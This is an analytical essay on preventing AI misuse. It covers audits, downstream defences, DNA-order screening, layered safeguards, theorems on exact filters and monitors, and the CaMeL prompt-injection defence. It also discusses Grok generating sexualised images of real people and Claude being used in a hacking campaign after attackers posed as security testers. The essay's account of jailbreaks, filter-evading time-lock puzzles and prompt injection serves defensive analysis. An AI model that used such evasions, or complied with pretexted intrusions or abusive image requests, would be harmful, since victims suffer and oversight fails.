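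Closing an account is also a strange example of the rule of law, because the company writes the policy, decides who broke it and enforces its decision by changing a setting. As Grimmelmann writes in *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia*, "whoever controls the software makes the rules". The customer has little say beforehand. Custers notes that somebody who dislikes a clause in a paper contract can cross it out before signing, whereas a website offers only a box to tick. A security researcher who loses her account by mistake may be able to appeal, and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but she can't vote out the policy's author. The democratic argument for rules therefore supports legislation much better than it supports usage policies.

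Supporters of rules can answer the complaint that the law acts too late by proposing checks in advance. The same problem arises with automated government decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) argues that legal challenges to these decisions come almost too late, because vulnerable people have already suffered by then. It proposes supplementing the work of courts and parliaments with risk and impact assessments and internal and external audits. Illinois takes a similar approach to AI in SB 315, which requires independent audits. Auditors can examine a company before anyone has misused its product, and can ask questions that outsiders have no right to ask.

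An audit can establish that a developer keeps usable logs, that its filters work about as well as it claims and that somebody reads the appeals, but it cannot itself stop the clerk or the spy. If the developer has no logs or filters, the auditor can only report that they are missing, and a regulator then has to order the company to build them.

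## The case for defending where the harm is done, and for layers

Even if a developer installs every log and filter an auditor asks for, its model will still polish a friendly letter for someone who plans to use it in a fraud. Supporters of the third view therefore want the main protection to be where the harm would happen, an approach they call downstream defence.

### What the model cannot see

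In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it, and that the model seldom has that information. The same email can be marketing or phishing, depending on a web page that the model never sees. A disinformation campaign can use even accurate news summaries from a model, because the campaigner adds the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about 50 times the effect of false material.

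If the developer responds by making the model stricter, the stricter model blocks honest users and still misses some of the dishonest ones. Most questions someone building a biological weapon would ask are ordinary laboratory questions, so the model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping someone build one.

Grimmelmann had a similar complaint about copy protection, but he wanted a judge to supply the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor look to defenses downstream that already have it. An email scanner can check where a link leads, and a social network can detect that hundreds of new accounts are posting the same story.

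Developers could instead give the model more context. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model with wide access to a user's personal information could judge intentions better. But the model would then hold data worth stealing, and giving it that access would break the basic security principle that a program should have only the access it needs. They expect that training models to refuse harmful requests will deter casual offenders and do little more.

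They are more hopeful about hosted models, because an investigator examining an account can read hundreds of requests together and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. That is much easier than judging one request in a second. Anthropic's discovery of the group that used Claude for spying is consistent with this, although Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to tell how well such monitoring worked.

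Narayanan and Kapoor would also change what testers look for. People can misuse any capable model, so we learn little from showing that misuse is possible. Testers should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, early enough for the likely victims to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor would give this job to outsiders, because a developer that built a working attack with its own model might have no way to prevent it, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that helps attackers.

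### When a limit belongs in the model

The essay is more moderate than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally made a third exception, for intimate images made without the subject's consent, but dropped it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think developers are right to block all nude images, because little is lost by doing so, whereas a model that refused to write emails would be hard to justify.

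The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with many of their points but rejects the general claim. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

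The exemptions fit his position well, and so does the reasoning about nude images, which amounts to weighing two costs. In rough terms, a developer should block a kind of request when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of such requests that come from people planning harm, H is the harm prevented by refusing one of those people, and B is what an honest user loses when refused. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm, H has to be more than 9,999 times B. Refusing to draft a business letter fails that test, since it barely hampers a fraudster who can write his own. Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious probably passes, because few people need the answer and an epidemic could kill thousands.

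H includes only the harm that the refusal itself prevents, so it falls towards zero if the person can easily get the same answer elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. O'Keefe's position is therefore strongest when the harm is very large and the model is one of few sources of help.

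### What is left to guard

The security engineer Eric Rescorla goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) says that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. He rates the safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective, but a well-funded attacker can run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The most anyone can do is make that attacker pay for his own computers and accept slightly worse results. Rescorla wants governments to concentrate on the consequences of misuse.

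How well that works depends on what an attacker still needs after getting the model's help. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons from published literature alone. They would still have needed nuclear material, which is much harder to get, so guarding the material works no matter what a model can explain. Chemical weapons are harder to control this way. Many ingredients are readily available, and non-state groups have already made and used sarin.

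More of the difficulty of making chemical and biological weapons lies in laboratory skill, where a model might help. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor played down this danger because information about pathogens was already online and the practical work was the hard part. Rescorla cites later evidence that models can beat experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique. Developers have also become more worried. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models after failing to rule out, through testing, that the models might help somebody create a biological weapon.

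Some downstream defences are weak because nobody has found a good place to put them. In 2025 a mother paid $15,000 after a faked version of her daughter told her she was in legal trouble. People recognise callers by face and voice, which AI can now copy, and no secure way of proving who is calling is widely used. Rescorla doesn't expect a complete or easy solution.

Supporters of downstream defence disagree about software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think that powerful AI often helps defenders more, because they can search their own systems and repair flaws first. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in this area. Rescorla finds that attackers currently benefit more from AI and may do so for some time, because they have similar tools and can use a flaw before everyone has installed the repair. His more recent account seems the better guide for now.

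He does mention a success. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But Mozilla had early access to the model, so this downstream defence worked partly because a limit at the source on who could use Mythos gave the defenders a head start.

Downstream defence also shifts the burden of misuse from the developer to everyone else, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Since any picture may now be a fake, we all have to change how we decide what to believe. The two think developers should bear some of the burden, but they know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

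### Checking orders for DNA

In biology, a better place for a check is at the companies that make DNA to order. Many laboratories send these companies a sequence, the string of letters that describes a DNA molecule, and receive the molecule itself. A dangerous design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes these companies as a critical checkpoint.

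*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes how a company screens orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the two types of nucleic acid. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents, and flags close matches for further review. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. This second check uses context that a chatbot lacks, because the company can call the institution and ask.

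The software detects known dangers well. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, report that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of the whole set correctly.

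A team led by Microsoft then tested whether the software would still recognise dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) found that it could not do so reliably. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands of altered versions passed undetected. The team, which included people from DNA companies and makers of screening software, wrote and deployed fixes. The preliminary version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2025), reports an average detection rate of 97 per cent across the fixed tools. The fixes focused on the altered proteins most likely to work as the originals do.

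The remaining 3 per cent are not necessarily usable weapons, because a redesigned protein may not work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins found evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, conclude that the repaired tools are effective against widely used design software, but warn that better design software could make the present method useless. The likely replacement, software that predicts what a sequence does, is not ready. Several members of the team work for companies that sell DNA or screening tools. This probably explains why the repairs came into use so quickly, but it also makes an independent test worthwhile.

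Most screening is voluntary, however, and standards vary from one company to another. A company that doesn't screen undoes some of the work of those that do. An American executive order of May 2025 stressed the importance of screening, but existing American requirements cover only federally funded research. A bill introduced in 2026 by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, S. 3741, would make screening mandatory and provide for enforcement. Britain, New Zealand and the European Union have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). This downstream defence therefore needs a rule requiring it, as the chip checks do.

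Microsoft supports the bill but calls screening "not a comprehensive solution". A laboratory with the right equipment can make a designed protein without ordering from anyone. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who worked on the *Science* study, notes that a 2023 executive order encouraged equipment makers to check their customers too. He wants several layers of control, so that one check can catch what another misses.

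### How much three layers add

The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same idea to AI systems as a whole. Its 2025 update, by Bengio and colleagues, describes four layers. Developers first train the model to avoid harmful behaviour, then add filters when they build it into a product. After release, they and others monitor how people use it, with help from tools such as watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a picture or text as AI-made. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it, which has its own section in the 2026 report. The 2025 update compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but the next slice may stop what gets through.

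How much protection this gives depends on where the holes are. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10 per cent of all attempts at misuse. The share that gets past all three is

P(first misses) × P(second misses what the first missed) × P(third misses what both missed)

If the layers fail independently, each of the three terms is 0.1 and the product is 0.001, so 0.1 per cent of attempts get through. If the same attempts defeat every layer, the second and third terms are 1, and 10 per cent get through. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts in these two cases and in one between them, where the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them.

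| How the failures overlap | Past the first layer | Past the second | Past the third | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Partly the same attempts | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Exactly the same attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the second and third layers add nothing, although each would look as good as before if tested alone. Layers can also do better than the top row if designers build each one to catch what the others tend to miss.

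Assuming that layers fail independently is risky for misuse, because the offender looks for attempts that pass every layer. A trained refusal, a filter on requests and a filter on replies all depend on much the same text, so a request that looks like honest work may pass all three. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model escapes the developer's filters and monitoring at once.

The two checks on a DNA order overlap less, because one examines the sequence and the other the customer. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) calls the customer check an independent safeguard, though not a substitute for examining the order. An outsider whose design gets past the software still has to pass as a legitimate customer. But the two checks are not fully independent, because a scientist at a real laboratory would pass the customer check easily and is also more likely than most people to have the skill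 to get past the software.

Repeated attempts also matter. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the provider closes his account after ten, his chance is about 1 per cent. The 2025 update reports that sophisticated attackers given ten tries get past current models' safeguards about half the time. Monitoring can be valuable even when it misses most single attempts, if it catches the offender early and he can't open another account. He can try as often as he likes with an open-weight model on his own computer, but a DNA company can still refuse his next order.

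## Which prohibitions software can enforce exactly

For some prohibitions, programmers can write a single control that stops every forbidden act and no permitted one, which makes several imperfect layers unnecessary. For others, such a control is provably impossible. The difference depends mostly on whether the prohibition concerns an action that software can observe or the meaning of a text.

In the November 2026 preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long work out which prohibitions software can enforce exactly on language models. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and no permitted ones. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because a filter can block everything or block nothing.

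### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter for a policy exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if a single algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given text.

If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the filter. The proof in the other direction starts with an exact filter and uses it to build the algorithm:

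1. Take any text.
2. Try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the filter the text and the prompt that led to it. An exact filter blocks the text if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise, so its verdict is the answer.

If no algorithm can decide a policy, no exact filter for it can exist. A larger budget doesn't help, and neither does using a second language model as the filter, because that model is an algorithm too.

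Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only 50, a programmer could list them and reverse the verdict on each, which would produce an exact filter, which an undecidable policy cannot have. The same argument rules out any other finite number. A filter that never misses a forbidden text therefore blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can read the text once from start to finish and look for each phrase. The program can also take some context into account, for example by banning one word unless a particular second word follows it. A user can still express the same idea in other words. The policy doesn't forbid those words, so the filter still enforces it exactly, but exact enforcement is of little use if the policy is poor.

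No software can exactly enforce a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's files. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P where it can't touch the files, then deletes them if P stops. An exact filter for file-deleting programs could therefore be used to determine whether any P stops, which Turing proved impossible. Software can't exactly enforce a ban on false statements either, even if the ban covers only arithmetic, although it can if the statements involve only addition.

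The proof also covers text that would lead a reader to do harm, but only if the reader carries out any written instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. A message asking this reader to carry out the second program leads to harm exactly when P stops, so no algorithm can recognise all the harmful messages. Real people misread instructions, lose interest and refuse, so Amer and colleagues warn that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion". It does not prove that filters against phishing emails must fail.

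### How much the theorem rules out

Commercial models stop at a maximum length, so they can't produce every text, and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Only finitely many texts exist up to any given length, so in principle a table that lists each text with the right verdict is an exact filter.

The table would be too large to build. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, texts of just 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, and the theorem doesn't rule that out for a particular model. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no general method can take the length limit and produce the right filter, so someone would have to find it another way.

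A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes and still be very accurate in ordinary use, because the theorem applies regardless of how often each text occurs. Suppose a finite list of texts covers 99.9 per cent of what a model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on the list blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks at most 0.1 per cent of outputs. The difficulty is classifying the listed texts correctly, which no single algorithm can do for every list.

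A low average error is less reassuring when somebody is looking for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the loss to expect from each use of the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the minimum harm such an output does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attempts succeed, and each success costs at least €1 million, the expected loss is at least €50 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else.

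The preprint also shows that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine for every filter, from its code, whether it ever misses a forbidden text. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular filter never does.

### Watching actions instead of reading text

The filter for file-deleting programs fails because it has to predict what a program will do. A monitor avoids this problem by letting the program run and stopping it just before it deletes a file.

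Amer and colleagues prove a companion theorem for monitors. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given sequence of actions breaks the policy. This is easy when the policy is a list of forbidden actions, because the algorithm only has to look for them in the sequence. A monitor can therefore easily enforce some prohibitions exactly that no algorithm could enforce exactly by reading the program. But if the forbidden action is to deliver a text with a forbidden meaning, the monitor has to classify the text before it goes out, which raises the original problem again.

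This work builds on Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which examined firewalls, operating-system kernels and other mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation occurs at a definite step and can't be repaired by anything the program does later. For example, a rule might ban a program from sending messages after it reads a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to keep track of whether the program has read a file. It allows every message before the program reads a file and stops the program at its first attempt to send one afterwards.

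A monitor can't enforce a rule that a shop must serve every customer who has paid. It can prevent the shop's software from doing anything except serving a customer, but it can't make the software serve her, because the software can stop. The software also never definitely breaks the rule, since it might still serve her later. With a ten-minute deadline, the software would definitely break the rule if it hadn't served her by then, but the monitor still couldn't enforce the rule, because it can't stop time from passing.

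This restriction matters fairly little for misuse, since most prohibitions concern things that must not happen. Secrecy is the main exception. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced with a different secret, but a monitor can check only what the program actually did. Schneider concluded that monitors can protect secrets only by enforcing a stricter rule, which also stops some harmless behaviour.

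His result assumes that the monitor detects every relevant step and can stop it, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is hard to meet because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor has to cover them all.

Exact enforcement is harder when an AI agent has broad access. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that an agent may not upload a copy of a particular file without first rewriting the copy. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, software can track each copy. If it has a general command line, the monitor receives each action as a line of text that could do almost anything, so it can enforce the rule only approximately. Companies therefore often have to remove an agent's most flexible tool to enforce a limit exactly.

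### What a €500 limit guarantees

Suppose a company forbids its agent to send any payment above €500. A monitor between the agent and the bank compares each amount with 500 and blocks anything larger. If every payment has to pass through the monitor, the agent is guaranteed not to send one above the limit.

Two payments of €499 obey the rule, although together they move €998. To prevent this, the monitor has to remember earlier payments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's approach to an assistant that sends email and money, and proves that a monitor can exactly enforce a daily cap for each recipient. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a new payment only if

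total so far + new payment ≤ cap

With a cap of €500, the first €499 transaction goes through, but the second fails because it would bring the total to €998. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't change.

| Rule | What the monitor has to check | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above €500 | The amount | Yes | Two payments of €499 |
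| At most €500 a day to each recipient | The amount, the recipient, the date and earlier payments | Yes | €499 to each of two accounts that one person controls |
| At most €500 a day in total | The amount, the date and earlier payments | Yes | €300 for a false invoice |
| No fraudulent payments | Whether the supplier did the work | No | Any fraud that looks genuine |

The last rule fails because nothing in a payment shows whether the supplier did the work, as with the clerk's false $4,900 bill. Ray's assistant has a similar rule, never to email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The monitor can check exactly whether a recipient is on the list, but it needs a fallible judge, such as another language model, to recognise personal data.

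The cap on the daily total limits the harm from fraud but cannot make fraud impossible. Even if every payment is fraudulent, the company loses at most €500 a day through this agent, or €182,500 a year.

Many defences for AI agents don't keep such totals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes most of them as checking one action or prompt at a time, whereas an attacker can cause harm through a series of actions that are each ordinary. Rules about whole sequences catch more of these attacks, but they may depend on records that the attacker can write to. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), finds that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

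More complicated rules are also harder for a company to check. Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. If the counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed number, as spending caps do, software can check this before the company relies on the rules.

### An agent that cannot take orders from an email

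CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls what an agent can do with data from outsiders. It defends against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page so that another person's agent will follow them. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks her agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder.

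1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything.
3. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its source. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted.
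4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the address. If the user already trusts it, the message goes. Otherwise the software can ask her to approve it.

Willison had proposed the two separate models in 2023, but in his version an attacker who controlled the email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The attacker can still do that in CaMeL, but the label triggers a check before anything leaves. The attacker also can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the email. This makes CaMeL a kind of monitor. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes its policies as constraints on the agent's observable actions, so security does not depend solely on the model resisting bad instructions.

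CaMeL protects only against misuse by outsiders. It assumes that the user's own request is honest, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If the clerk asks it to pay his false invoice, the privileged model will write a program that does so.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

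In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report a much larger drop in usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where CaMeL was only half as useful with its policy checks on as with them off. Banking is probably a hard case, because an agent that pays a bill usually has to take the amount and the payee from a document it can't trust, so the checks that make the guarantee possible interfere with the task.

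This approach has other drawbacks. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Programmers have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this a modest, one-time job. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Users who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that they have not fully solved prompt injection.

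Checks on actions can also increase usefulness. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks raised the number of tasks completed on one benchmark, because they stopped forbidden actions that would have made the task impossible to complete.

CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that secrets can leak despite its labels, partly because the labels can miss what an outsider could infer from a step the program skipped. Schneider identified this same difficulty with secrecy. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof about how its labels work, and it was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks on it still succeeded, so the proof does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

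### Filters that would be exact but too slow

An exact filter might exist but take too long to run. Developers generally want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. If it needed as much, they might as well use the filter in place of the model, and they would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a prompt filter that uses little computation can't always work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can be encoded quickly but take at least a set amount of computation to decode. One version relies on a long chain of multiplications that cryptographers believe nobody can shorten, even with many computers at once.

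Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds of computation to solve, and the model has a minute while the filter has one second. The model can recover a request hidden in the puzzle, but the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. A filter with a minute could solve it too, so the obstacle is computing time, not decidability. Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on answers can fail even with more computing time than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

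These results depend on unproven but widely held assumptions in cryptography, and they show only that some models can defeat filters that use little computation. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but say that weaknesses that looked contrived have turned out to be real before. They mention thieves who exploited one in 2016 to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. This precedent is a good reason not to promise that such a filter will catch everything.

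The theorem doesn't justify the broader conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, because it applies only to some models. It also concerns only filters that cannot examine the model's weights, and a developer who has the weights could design a filter that does. A spending limit avoids the problem because the agent has to send the bank an ordinary number, which the monitor can compare with 500 however well an attacker disguises the request.

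### Guarantees and error rates

A supplier can therefore guarantee that its agent will never pay out more than €500 a day if it has found every way money can leave, but it can't guarantee that the agent will never assist a fraud. For prohibitions like the one on fraud, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, and naming someone to review the mistakes. They also warn that a stricter filter isn't necessarily safer, because it may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

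Ray's example of such a target is to miss at most 5 per cent of violations while blocking at most 10 per cent of legitimate actions. His experiments suggest this will be hard to meet. In 949 test runs, a small language model that judged each action cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and 5 only with it, because a blocked agent may try something else. A developer who tests a judge only on recordings of an unguarded agent would miss those 5 attacks.

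## Harms in the content, in the action and in the purpose

Ray's judge probably blocked so many honest actions because it often lacked the fact it needed to decide the case. Software can detect some kinds of misuse with much less guesswork. A sexual picture of a child is harmful as soon as it exists, so the picture itself gives a filter nearly all the evidence it needs. When a hacker's agent copies a hospital's patient records, the evidence is in what the agent does to the hospital's computers. But a phishing email can match a marketing email word for word, and then only the sender's purpose separates them. In other cases, each request is innocent and the harm comes from combining the answers. An institution can also use accurate answers to track people it wants to silence.

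| Where the harm shows | Example | What a control has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The content | A sexual image of a child | What the image shows |
| An action | Copying patient records | Which system the agent is using, and with whose login |
| The purpose | A break-in described as a security test | Whether the target agreed to it |
| The sum | Military purchasing spread over many routine questions | Which requests belong together |
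| An institution's use | Daily briefings on dissidents | Who reads the output and what they do next |

Many real cases fit more than one row.

### Pictures that are harmful in themselves

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in about 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH used AI to help sort the sample and classed 12,995 images as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the CCDH's estimate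 that 23,000 of these were of children.

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that the CCDH's broad definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or determine whether anybody had consented. The figure of 3 million therefore shows how freely Grok made such images, but not how many people were wronged.

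X first limited image-making to paying subscribers, who are easier to identify. In mid-January it announced two filters in a statement that DW quotes. One was meant to stop all users from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. The other blocked users from generating such pictures through Grok on X where the pictures are illegal.

The announcement left other routes to Grok open. Matthews (2026) reported on 15 January that staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in photographs, and that Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, had used Grok's separate website to generate nudity that Grok on X would not produce. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), sometimes telling it that the people in the pictures had not consented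 or would be humiliated. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of Reuters' 55 prompts at first, and with 29 of 43 in a later round. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public flood of images had subsided by then, and dev.ua says that Grok was not producing full nudity.

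Reuters also tried similar requests on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all of them refused. The test was small, but it suggests that Grok's failure resulted more from xAI's choices about what to block than from limits on what a filter can recognise.

Consent is still a problem for filters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, it isn't visible in a picture. The Reuters reporters supplied the information about consent themselves, but somebody who wants to humiliate an ex-girlfriend will not. A developer can avoid the question by forbidding more than the harm itself, such as all sexualised edits of real people's photographs. A swimwear shop would then need another tool to edit pictures of its own models, but that is a small loss. Images of children raise no question of consent, although the filter still has to estimate age from a picture and will sometimes get it wrong.

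The European Union now requires developers to build such limits. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use AI systems in the Union that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent. The maximum fine matches that for the AI Act's other bans. According to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and providers of image tools must filter content, block forbidden requests and review reports of abuse. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says the ban also covers services without sufficient protections, so a general image tool can break the law even if its maker never meant it for this use.

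The EU's ban on nudify apps covers intimate body parts and explicit sexual acts, so it may not apply to fake bikini pictures, even though one of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was part of the scandal that led to the ban. Victims must also be identifiable, and in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that this sets the threshold for protection too high. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

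On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. One day is too short to judge a law, but unlike Grok, these websites exist to make the forbidden pictures, so they have no reason to install a filter, however accurate it is. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make these pictures harder to create and at least to force large companies to think more about protection.

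### Actions on other people's computers

A €500 cap works because the company controls its agent's only route to the bank. A hacker's agent runs on the hacker's own computer with tools he chose, so nobody else can limit what it attempts, but the permissions on the victim's systems can stop it.

In 2025, for example, a group used Claude for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which calls the group GTG-1002, estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. Claude searched each target's network for weaknesses, broke in, collected logins and tried them on other systems. Human operators approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing it.

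Each of those steps was an action on a machine that somebody else administered. Claude could copy every database that a stolen login opened. The spies got less if the login opened only one database or needed approval from a second device, regardless of what they had told Claude. In a later case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals used one stolen developer's credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A credential with fewer privileges would probably have slowed them down.

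The provider can also monitor actions, because a hosted model's instructions to its tools pass through the provider's computers. At its peak, GTG-1002 generated thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but a handful of break-ins had already succeeded. A stricter monitor might have detected the attack sooner, but it might also flag legitimate tests, because companies pay security firms to attack their networks and these tests can generate just as much activity.

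### A break-in described as a test

GTG-1002's operators used that resemblance. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. They mostly used open-source tools that honest testers also use. Unlike the operators, an honest tester has the target's agreement, usually in a contract, but Claude could not tell from the requests whether such an agreement existed.

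A provider could require the owner of a network to confirm a test before the model takes part. Software can check for that permission, so the user's cover story would no longer matter. But this requirement would also stop researchers who look for flaws without being asked, whom American prosecutors have decided not to charge. It would also work only for tasks that name a target, and much of a hacker's work, such as writing a tool, does not.

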